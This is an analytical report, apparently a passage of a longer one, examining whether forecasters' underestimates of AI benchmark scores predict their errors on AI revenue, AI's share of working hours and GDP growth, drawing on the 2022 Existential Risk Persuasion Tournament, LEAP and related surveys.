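# Whether forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks predict their errors on AI's economic effects

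## What the two kinds of question ask, and how their errors can be compared

In recent years, several research groups have asked the same people to forecast both AI test scores and AI's economic effects. For test scores, they asked what score the best AI system would reach on a given test by a given date. For economic effects, they asked how much AI companies would sell, how many working hours would involve AI, or how fast the economy would grow. Many of the test scores are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that people underestimated them. Most of the economic outcomes won't be known for years. If the low forecasts of test scores come from a general habit of forecasters, their forecasts of AI's economic effects are probably too low as well, and anyone who plans by those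 forecasts should plan for larger effects. If the cause is specific to test scores, it gives no reason to adjust the economic forecasts.

Four sets of forecasts are relevant: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 2025 AI Digest survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, and a survey on growth and employment that ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

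### Tournaments, panels and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask many people the same questions about the future, wait for the answers, and reward the people who came closest. Each question needs resolution criteria, which name in advance the source and date that will settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament (XPT) had 169 participants and rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. An expert panel differs mainly in that it surveys the same people repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe sending five or six questions about once a month to computer scientists, economists, and people who work in AI companies or on AI policy. They plan to repeat some questions every year to see who changed their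 mind.

Both formats often include superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament funded in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their skill seems to be real. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But they earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions, and how much of their skill carries over to AI is an open question.

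For an event that either happens or does not, a forecaster gives a probability. Forecasting a quantity is harder, and *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* describes two methods. In the usual tournament method, organisers divide the possible range into bins and forecasters give each bin a probability. In the other, forecasters name quantiles directly. LEAP uses the second method, and its forecasters normally give three quantiles. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the 25th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below the 50th percentile, or median, and a 75% chance of falling below the 75th. In this report, "spread" means the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which shows how unsure the forecaster is. A group's median forecast is the middle value among its members' medians, sometimes after the researchers give more weight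 to kinds of people who seldom responded to the invitation.

Scoring turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. For probabilities, the common penalty is the Brier score, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives as (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. For quantiles, if the forecaster names q as the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, LEAP uses a penalty of τ(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when y is below q. A 25th percentile forecast that is ten points above the outcome therefore gets a penalty of 7.5, while one that is ten points below gets 2.5. At the median, the two penalties are equal. Both the Brier score and this quantile penalty are "proper", which means that people get their best expected score by reporting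 what they believe.

### Test scores, AI's own economy, and the whole economy

A benchmark question is about what score AI systems will reach on a fixed test, or when they will reach a given score. For example, LEAP asked forecasters for the highest percentage of FrontierMath problems that any AI model will have solved by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. LEAP told forecasters that the best model in April 2025 had solved 19%. Because the highest score to date cannot fall, Murphy and colleagues raised every answer below 19% to 19% before they analysed the results. If FrontierMath's developer alters the problems, the organisers will try to have new models run on the original set so that the test stays fixed.

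The economic questions are of two kinds. One kind uses AI-sector measures, which count AI sales, spending or use directly. For example, LEAP asks what percentage of US working hours people will spend with help from generative AI, according to a survey in which workers report their own use. Such a survey is a much less reliable measure than a maths test. Forecasters saw a starting value of 2%, which came from an early version of a research paper. The later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A forecaster who had expected use to stay at 2% would therefore appear wrong by a factor of two, even if nobody's use had changed. Dollar measures can also be incomplete. The investment series that LEAP uses covers private deals, and its publisher warns that it may leave out spending by listed companies and the building of data centres.

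An economy-wide measure covers a whole country, so AI is only one of many influences on it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ask for the average annual growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. A forecaster who was right about AI could still overestimate growth because of a recession, and one who was wrong about AI could still forecast growth accurately because another industry boomed.

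### Why accuracy scores do not settle the matter

The Brier score does not show whether a forecaster expected too much or too little of AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI system will pass some test this year, and it does. The score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. The same forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI companies' revenue will pass $30 billion, and it does not. The score is (0.7 − 0)², again 0.49, although the forecaster expected too little of AI in the first case and too much in the second. The quantile penalty has the same limitation at the median, where errors of equal size above and below get the same penalty. Averaging these penalties also hides consistent bias. A person who is always ten points too low gets the same average penalty as one who is ten points too low half the time and ten points too high the other half, though only the first makes a consistent error that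 could be corrected.

Finding out whether forecasters habitually predict too high or too low requires signed errors, which keep the direction of each miss. Error here means outcome minus forecast, so a positive error is an underprediction. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, also separates this kind of bias from accuracy, with a heading for each.

The sign of an error can mean different things on different questions. When a question asks for a date, a forecast later than the event is an underprediction, because the forecaster expected slower progress, so the subtraction has to be reversed. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, is harder to classify. If AI pushes people out of work, participation falls, and a forecaster who missed this would have named too high a figure. By the plain definition that is an overprediction,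 even though the forecaster underestimated AI's effect. Murphy and colleagues have the same problem in their charts and flip some questions so that one direction always means faster progress.

Signed errors, which show whether a forecast was too high or too low, are hard to interpret for probabilities. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% counts as too low, including a sensible 90%, so a consistent bias shows up only over many such questions. Most of the economic forecasts give a median with a range around it, which makes the error on a single outcome easier to interpret.

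### Three scales for an error

A maths score 15 points above the forecast can't be compared directly with a revenue figure $20 billion above the forecast, because the units differ. Tournament organisers face this problem when they award prizes across questions, and LEAP rescales its penalties to allow for differences in difficulty and size. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) offers a version of a standard score for whole probability distributions that does not depend on the unit of measurement. Both methods produce penalties, which don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. Signed errors, which do show this, can be put on one of three scales.

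The log ratio, ln(outcome ÷ median forecast), is the natural measure of error for dollar amounts. It is +0.69 when the outcome is twice the forecast and −0.69 when it is half, regardless of currency or industry size. It doesn't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as GDP growth, where the error has to be measured as a simple difference in percentage points.

Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so ratios between them are misleading. A score of 60%, for example, cannot double. The usual solution is to measure errors in log-odds. A score of p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 60% has odds of 1.5 and 75% has odds of 3. The error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast odds and the actual odds. On this scale, a move from 50% to 60% counts for 0.41 and a move from 89% to 99% counts for 2.50, which fits the idea that the last problems on a test are the hardest. Near the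 top, however, a few faulty problems could determine the size of the error, and log-odds are undefined at exactly 100%. For small percentages, the log ratio and the difference in log-odds are nearly equal. If AI's share of working hours goes from 2% to 4%, the log ratio is 0.69 and the difference in log-odds is 0.71.

The remaining scale is the percentile at which the outcome falls in the forecaster's own distribution. An outcome at the 50th percentile matches the median, and the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to anything above the 95th. This scale works for any quantity. It also has a built-in standard, because a forecaster with no bias and well-judged ranges should see outcomes above the 75th percentile on a quarter of questions and below the 25th on another quarter. It works less well in the tails, because placing an outcome there requires fitting a curve through only three quantiles,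 and Murphy and colleagues warn that their own curves may be less reliable outside the middle half. Without a fitted curve, an outcome far above the forecast can only be placed somewhere above the 75th percentile.

How surprising an outcome looks also depends on whether it is compared with one expert's distribution or a pooled one. Murphy and colleagues pool their experts' distributions and find that 49% of the variation in the pooled distribution comes from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The pooled distribution is therefore usually wider than a typical expert's, and the same outcome looks less surprising against it.

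### An invented panel

Suppose a panel forecasts a test score, AI companies' revenue and GDP growth for the coming year. The table shows the results. The last column assumes that each forecast follows a bell curve on the scale of its own error.

| Question | Median (25th to 75th percentile) | Outcome | Signed error | Spread on the same scale | Error ÷ spread | Percentile of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
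| Test score | 60% (43% to 75%) | 75% | 0.693 (log-odds) | 1.38 | 0.50 | 75th |
| AI revenue | $20bn ($16bn to $25bn) | $40bn | 0.693 (log ratio) | 0.446 | 1.55 | 98th |
| GDP growth | 2.3% (1.8% to 2.8%) | 2.5% | 0.2 (percentage points) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 61st |

The first two errors are the same number because the odds of a correct answer and the revenue in dollars were both twice what the panel forecast. But a doubling of odds isn't necessarily as large an event as a doubling of dollars, so comparing the errors requires dividing each by the spread of the panel's own forecast. The panel had allowed for a wide range of test scores, and 75% was at the edge of the middle half of that range. It was far more confident about revenue, and $40 billion was well outside the range it considered plausible. After the division, the revenue error is about three times as large as the test error. The error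 on GDP growth, which was in a third unit, can be compared in the same way.

Dividing by the spread creates a new problem. If the panel had given a range of $10 billion to $40 billion for revenue, with the same median and outcome, the divided error would have been 0.50, the same as for the test score. A large divided error can therefore mean that the forecast was far off or that the forecaster was too confident, so readers also need the plain error to tell which.

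### What "predict" can mean

The claim that benchmark errors predict economic errors has at least three readings, and people slide between them easily.

The simplest comparison is whether a panel whose median was too low on benchmark scores was also too low on the economic questions. This requires only the medians and the outcomes, but there are few outcomes. Even an ideal forecaster's median falls below the outcome half the time, so if the two kinds of error were independent, one underprediction of each kind would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Adding benchmarks helps less than one might hope, because their errors can share a cause. If a single unexpectedly good model raises the scores on five benchmarks in the same year, the five errors are closer to one observation than to five.

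Another reading is whether the individual forecasters who were furthest off on test scores were also furthest off on revenue. Testing this requires each person's forecasts. All forecasters face the same outcome on any one question, so subtracting their forecasts from it reverses their order but leaves the gaps between them unchanged. With one benchmark question and one economic question, the correlation between people's signed errors therefore equals the correlation between their forecasts, and one could compute it before either outcome was known. A positive correlation would show only that people who expect high scores also tend to expect high revenue. To learn whether people who are inaccurate on one subject are also inaccurate on the other, one has to compare the sizes of their errors, preferably over many questions.

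The last reading concerns pass-through, which is how much, if at all, a person would change their economic forecast after correcting their view of AI's abilities. The growth survey can be used to estimate this because Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, as well as the probability of each. Say the invented panel expects growth of 2.0%, 2.4% and 3.0% in the three cases and gives them probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%. If we treat each growth figure as the average for its case, the overall forecast is 2.33%. Now suppose the panel learns that AI is moving faster than it thought and changes the probabilities to 15%, 45% and 40%. This large change in its view of AI raises the growth forecast to 2.58%, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point.

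An estimate of this kind has two limits. First, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional forecast does not answer a causal question. A person who imagines rapid AI progress may also be imagining heavy investment or a friendly government, and those would cause some of the extra growth. Second, the scenarios cover far more than test performance. They include robots in homes and factories, and an AI system's ability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person's. Someone who was badly wrong about a maths benchmark could learn the true score and still see little reason to change the probabilities they gave the scenarios.

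Evidence for one of these readings is not evidence for the others. Every member of a panel might be too low on both subjects even if the ranking of members on one was unrelated to their ranking on the other. Or the rankings might match closely in a panel whose median revenue forecast was exactly right. When the two errors run in opposite directions, pass-through can even make the growth forecast worse. Suppose growth in the invented example had been 2.1% because firms adopted AI more slowly than the panel expected. The panel would have been too low on the test and too high on growth, and the better view of AI would have raised its growth forecast from 2.33% to 2.58%, further from the actual figure.

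## The competing answers: a habit of forecasters, or a feature of the questions

Forecasters may underestimate AI benchmark scores because they tend to underestimate anything that grows quickly, or because of something specific to benchmarks. An intermediate view is that they also underestimate how much AI is sold and used, but that their error is smaller for economy-wide figures.

### Exponential growth bias

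A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are bad at extrapolating this kind of growth. Stango and Zinman call this exponential growth bias, which they define as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*).

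*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. Each value is about 2.7 times the last, so the index should reach 22,026 by 1980, but most people guess far less. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found a pattern in such guesses in an experiment published in 1975. If the true series is e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x counts the years, people continue it as if it were (αe^(βb))^x. Here α is a constant close to 1, and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example b is 1, so a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 each year and arrives at about 400 for 1980. Continuing the last increase in a straight line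 would give 613, which is only slightly closer.

Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people do better with falling series than with rising ones. They showed 35 Utrecht students 21 falling series, allowed 30 seconds for each, and asked for intuitive estimates without formulas. One group estimated the value in 1980. The median student took account of 54% to 65% of the growth rate, depending on the size of the starting numbers, and the best quarter of students got the answers about right. The weakest quarter did little better than people had done with rising series. The other group estimated when the series would reach a certain level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even fairly weak students answered 1980 or 1982. If that held for AI, forecasters would make smaller errors when asked for a date than when asked for a score. The experiment is only a hint of this, because none of the students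 had to date a rising series.

It is less clear that a bias found in students with 30 seconds to answer would affect a superforecaster with a spreadsheet. More information doesn't seem to cure it, according to a follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that mathematical training doesn't reliably remove it either. The bias also matters outside the laboratory. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people saw the spread of the coronavirus as linear, and that correcting this increased their support for distancing.

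*Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones, which it can't. It also reports that people greatly overrate the accuracy of their own answers. Professional forecasters find the arithmetic easy, so any remaining error has to come from not noticing that a quantity compounds or from choosing too low a rate. Choosing too low a rate seems to be the more common error in forecasts of AI revenue. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, read the reasons people gave for their revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey. Many had apparently accounted for compounding by multiplying current revenue by two or three for each year, but that factor turned out to be too small.

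Exponential growth bias could lower forecasts of any AI-sector measure that compounds, including revenue and, while it is still small, AI's share of working hours. GDP also compounds, but so slowly that the bias hardly matters. Growth of 2% a year for five years raises GDP by 10.4%, and a person who added the annual rates would say 10%. The growth survey asks for an average annual rate, so forecasters don't need to compound at all.

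The bias might still affect GDP forecasts indirectly. Suppose a forecaster bases a growth forecast on AI companies' sales, which start at 0.1% of GDP and triple every year. If every dollar of sales counts as extra output and the rest of the economy stands still, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, roughly 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. A forecaster who expected the first year's increase to repeat each year would miss nearly all of this growth. But the assumptions are generous, since some sales replace other sales, and forecasters who start from the economy's past growth rate never do this calculation.

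### Averaging trends and reading scores in a straight line

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that most groups had expected too little progress, except the leaders of AI companies, who had mostly expected slightly too much. He has also described two more specific mistakes of his own.

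One of his mistakes was to average two trends. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often ended up about halfway between the old trend and the new one. These forecasts were too low because the faster pace continued. He also says he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further.

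This isn't obviously a bias. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 8 points a year until 2024 and by 16 points a year afterwards. A forecaster who thinks the two rates are equally likely from now on might reasonably predict 12 points a year. After two years, this forecast is 8 points too low if the fast trend holds and 8 points too high if the old one returns. Averaging therefore underpredicts only when a recent acceleration persists, and it would overpredict if AI progress slowed down.

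Forecasters who average an older trend with a newer one could easily underestimate AI companies' revenue, though here the older trend comes from other companies. According to data from the investor ICONIQ, cited in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, once a fast-growing software company's revenue has passed $50 million, its growth rate usually falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If the rate fell by a third each time, a company growing by 200% a year would be growing by 133% after one doubling and 89% after two. OpenAI and Anthropic broke this pattern by growing at more than 100% a year when they already had billions of dollars in revenue. Anyone who relied on the pattern would have underestimated their revenue, even after forecasting every test score perfectly. A low revenue forecast is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster misjudges AI itself.

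Forecasters have little opportunity to make the averaging mistake with GDP, because growth has not recently accelerated and there is no fast trend to average with the slow one. Todd writes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared. If AI did speed up growth, forecasters might then make the mistake because they were unsure whether the new rate would last.

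Todd's other mistake was to treat percentage scores as linear. He had been equating a rise from 2% to 4% with one from 10% to 12%, and had not fully appreciated that it is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, the rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81, and the rise from 10% to 12% is 0.20. Counting each doubling as an equal step is therefore approximately right, but only for low scores.

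The resulting errors can be very large. Suppose the best score on a new test rises from 2% to 10% in a year. A straight line gives 18% after another year and 26% after two, but if progress is steady in log-odds, the scores will be 38% and 77%. On a test that AI systems have nearly mastered, a straight line gives forecasts that are too high. After a rise from 80% to 90%, it reaches 100% the next year, while steady progress in log-odds reaches only 95%. So if straight-line extrapolation explains the low forecasts, they should occur mostly on tests where AI systems started with low scores, and forecasts for nearly solved tests should be about right or too high.

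Some people in the AI Digest survey did not read scores this way, and argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If others corrected the same mistakes, errors in their early forecasts of test scores would be a poor guide to errors in their later economic forecasts.

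The straight-line mistake could directly affect forecasts of one economic measure, AI's share of working hours. That share is a low percentage that may follow a similar S-shaped curve, so after a rise from 2% to 4%, a forecaster might expect 6% next when it is heading for 8%. Revenue isn't a percentage, and drawing a straight line through it is exponential growth bias again. GDP growth is a percentage, but it has no ceiling at 100% and nobody expects it to follow an S-shaped curve. Labour force participation has that ceiling, but the rate is near the middle of the scale and moves slowly, so a straight line and a line in log-odds are almost the same.

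### How benchmark questions could produce their own errors

One argument for blaming the benchmarks is that AI developers try to raise test scores. Anthropic often lists SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, first when it announces a new model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to improve scores on it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says companies have spent billions of dollars on experts, including people with doctorates and medical degrees, to write questions and model answers aimed at the skills the tests measure. A score can therefore rise much faster than the broader ability the test was supposed to represent.

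AI companies also try hard to raise their revenue, though none is trying to raise national GDP. Training a model on practice problems isn't enough to raise revenue, because customers pay for work on problems that nobody prepared for the model.

Still, optimisation for tests only makes forecasts too low if forecasters underestimate it. Several people in the AI Digest survey clearly didn't. They predicted high scores on SWE-Bench Verified because companies were working on it, and the median forecast for that test was too high. Anyone who blames optimisation for low forecasts must also argue that most forecasters don't know how much effort goes into optimising for a test, or that this effort has kept growing faster than they expected.

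Question writers also prefer tests on which scores have room to rise, because a test on which AI systems already score 97% makes a dull question. They have to ask early. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that AI systems get close to the highest possible score. Questions written soon after a test comes out therefore tend to cover the period when scores rise fastest, which is when the straight-line mistake causes the largest errors. The test's design can add to the effect. If its makers discard every problem that today's best model solves, that model's starting score will be low partly because of its particular weaknesses, and a different model of the same general ability may score much higher.

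Forecasters who know about this selection can allow for it, because they see the starting score and can look up how quickly earlier tests saturated. Selection also affects questions about AI revenue, which organisers ask partly because revenue has been rising so fast. It affects questions about GDP growth much less, because organisers ask those whatever the economy is doing.

The best score to date on a benchmark can only go up, but this doesn't by itself make a well-calibrated median forecast too low. A forecaster who knows that the score can't fall gives no probability to anything below the current best, which raises the median. Suppose the best score is now 20%, and a well-calibrated forecaster gives equal chances to final scores of 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%. The median is 40%, and the outcome is above it two times in five, below it two times in five, and equal to it one time in five.

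The rule can make the average error misleading. In this example the errors are −20, −10, 0, +20 and +50 points, which average +8, although the forecaster has made no mistake. The average is also positive in log-odds. There is more room above the median than below it, so when the forecast is far off, the outcome is usually higher. Counting how often outcomes are above the median avoids the problem. Average errors on skewed dollar forecasts can mislead in the same way, though using log ratios often reduces the skew.

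A forecaster can also go wrong by answering about a typical new model when the question is about the best of many. Suppose companies release ten models in a year, and each has an even chance of scoring above 50% on a benchmark. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one model succeeds would be 99.9%. Real models resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above one half. Revenue questions don't have this problem. The AI Digest survey, for example, added up three companies' revenues, so a strong company could offset a weak one, but the weak one's revenue still counted.

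### Impressive models and useful ones

A deeper reason to separate test scores from economics is that the scores may be poor measures of usefulness. Epoch AI points out that someone who expects human-level AI to arrive late need not expect slow progress on tests, because they may think the tests measure the wrong thing. It calls this a crucial difference between the views of the forecasters Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

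Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, writes that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. He thinks that people who extrapolate AI progress are extrapolating a sense of how impressive the systems are, and that nobody knows how impressive a system must be to do most remote jobs. He prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that remote-capable jobs pay roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, based on about $7.4 trillion in the US. If the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at a constant rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and his median estimate for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years away.

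He also had a more direct reason to doubt that better models bring in more money. By his estimate in April 2025, AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip's worth of computing power. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, although models had become far more capable, so all the growth in revenue came from using more chips. This doesn't prove that test scores rose without any effect on earnings. Better models could have raised total revenue while leaving revenue per chip unchanged, because customers might not have wanted so much more computing power if the models had stayed as they were in 2022.

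Lifland gives test scores more weight. He extrapolates progress on a test of AI research tasks, then adds time for the parts of the job that the test leaves out, so he doesn't claim that a high score shows that a system can do the job. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he wrote that respondents to the AI Digest survey had forecast test scores about right and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which he said would naively suggest that human-level AI is on course for 2030. Erdil would presumably reject that inference even if every test score had matched its forecast exactly. Their methods have since become slightly more alike, because Lifland's group added revenue to its model in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

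Patel's position is closer to Erdil's. He remarks that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described recent work that involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel thinks the reply missed that people are valuable to employers precisely because they don't need a separate training programme for each small part of their work. A model might learn to recognise macrophages in one laboratory's slides and then need new training for the next laboratory. Patel also rejects the idea that businesses are merely slow to adopt AI, arguing that companies would already be spending trillions of dollars on models that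 could do what skilled employees do.

Revenue is a problem for Patel's view, as Epoch AI noted when it discussed his remark. AI companies' sales grew faster in 2025 than either side had expected, which suggests that models were also becoming useful faster than expected. Sales have kept growing quickly since then. In December 2025 Patel expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and Todd puts the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion already by July 2026. Patel could reply that this is still a small fraction of what knowledge workers earn. That would be a fair point about how far AI has to go, but it wouldn't show that usefulness is growing slowly.

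Newer benchmarks try to close the gap by using tasks from paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on three of these to go together with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, also from Epoch AI, similarly gives a 50% chance that by mid-2028 AI will do one of its writer's tasks well enough to use, but warns that this is not a forecast of the writer losing the job. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more favourable to benchmarks, arguing that many of the abilities they cover would be valuable if AI could use them in ordinary work.

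The habit answer could be true even if Erdil and Patel are right that a high test score is weak evidence of economic value. A cautious temperament could lead a forecaster to guess too low on both test scores and revenue, even if the two quantities were unrelated. Erdil and Patel's argument does weaken pass-through, because a forecaster who agreed with them would have little reason to raise a revenue forecast after a surprisingly high test score.

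Some people go further and expect forecasters' economic errors to be in the opposite direction from their benchmark errors. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra calls it conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate usefulness in the real world, though her own errors for 2025 were the reverse. This expectation naturally extends the view that tests are poor proxies. If forecasters read too much usefulness into high scores, their economic forecasts will be too high.

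### Errors that fade with distance from AI

The remaining answer is that forecasters' errors about AI are large for test scores, smaller for AI-sector measures, and hard to detect for economy-wide ones. Todd's review fits this answer. He found that AI revenue had beaten forecasts, while the lack of large effects on GDP and jobs was about what most people had expected.

A plausible reason for such a pattern is that an unexpectedly good model raises test scores and attracts customers, so a forecaster who failed to expect it is likely to be too low on both scores and revenue. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips the companies can obtain, so the two errors may differ in size. GDP depends on all of these and on many things unrelated to AI.

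Part of the fading is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster expects GDP growth of 2.2%, of which AI contributes 0.2 percentage points, and AI actually contributes 0.4. The forecaster has underestimated AI's contribution by half. If everything else goes as expected, the GDP forecast is only 0.2 points too low, and a modest fall in house building or exports could cancel the error. So a general habit of underestimating AI could exist without showing up in the GDP figures. Dividing the error by the forecaster's spread won't reveal it, because most of that spread reflects uncertainty about the rest of the economy.

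The fading could also be caused by bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy, which some economists expect to limit growth however capable AI becomes. If they are right, forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities may still be right about its contribution to growth. The two explanations lead to the same results while AI's contribution is small, but to different results if it becomes large. Under the arithmetical explanation, a habit of underestimating AI would eventually produce obvious errors in growth forecasts, whereas bottlenecks would prevent those errors.

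### What each answer predicts

In the table, "too low" means that most outcomes show more AI progress, or a larger effect of AI, than the median forecast. For labour force participation, which AI may reduce, it means an outcome below the median forecast.

| Answer | Benchmark questions | AI-sector measures | Economy-wide measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General habit | Too low | Too low | Too low, though possibly by an amount that other influences hide |
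| Feature of benchmark questions | Too low, especially on new tests and tests that developers target | No consistent direction, or too high if forecasters trust test scores too much | No consistent direction, or too high for the same reason |
| Gradient | Too low | Too low, usually by less relative to the spread | Little or no consistent error |

AI-sector outcomes are the most useful evidence for now, partly because many of the figures come out within a year or two of the forecast. The benchmark answer predicts that forecasters won't consistently underestimate AI revenue or use, while the other two answers predict that they will. A low revenue forecast would not refute the benchmark answer, because a forecaster could make that error by expecting AI companies' growth to slow as other software companies' growth has. Consistent underestimates across several AI-sector measures, including ones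 like working hours where the software-company pattern doesn't apply, would be harder to reconcile with the benchmark answer.

Only the economy-wide measures can distinguish a general habit from a gradient, and given the arithmetic above, a few years of accurate GDP forecasts won't be enough. Forecasts of other technologies can test part of the habit explanation sooner. Exponential growth bias isn't specific to AI, so people who have it should also underestimate the growth of solar panels, batteries and anything else that has been growing exponentially, while people who only doubt AI should not.

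## The 2022 tournament: AI scores forecast too low, climate technology too high

The XPT is an early test of whether forecasters underestimate every new technology, because its superforecasters answered questions about both AI and climate technology. They underestimated how well AI systems would do on benchmarks and overestimated the two climate technologies whose results the organisers have highlighted.

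### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on subjects such as climate, nuclear policy or AI. A post that Williams wrote with the Institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the reverse. The discrepancy hardly matters for comparing the groups, since they were nearly equal in size on either count.

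In the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally read another team's reasoning. Persuasion rewards were meant for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The teams competed for money, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an account by the blogger Scott Alexander. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but the groups mostly didn't.

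The participants discussed their forecasts so much that it is hard to treat all 169 as independent, since a persuasive argument could push many forecasts in the same wrong direction. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people who misjudged language models then may have learned from the experience.

The Institute's September 2025 accuracy study covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. These questions concern bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

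### Four results on AI

Three of the AI questions were about language models' test scores. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

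| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures are best read as the chance of a result at least as good as the real one, because a test score can take so many values that the probability of any exact score would be tiny. On that reading, the MATH score fell at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th percentile of the experts'. All eight figures are below 50%, so every result was better than each group's median forecast. But the experts' forecast for QuALITY was only slightly too low, since the result fell at about the 56th percentile of their distribution.

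Events that a good forecaster considers 9% likely should still happen about one time in eleven, but over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's figures in a table like this one should average about 50%. If the four results were independent, an unbiased forecaster's average would be as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in 1,000 attempts, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25.

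But two of the results concern mathematics, and all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amounted to a single surprise, an unbiased superforecaster should expect one like it about one time in ten, and an unbiased expert about one time in four. The results were presumably somewhere between a single surprise and four independent ones. So there is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters were biased about AI tests in 2022, and rather weak evidence that the experts were.

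### Hydrogen and captured carbon

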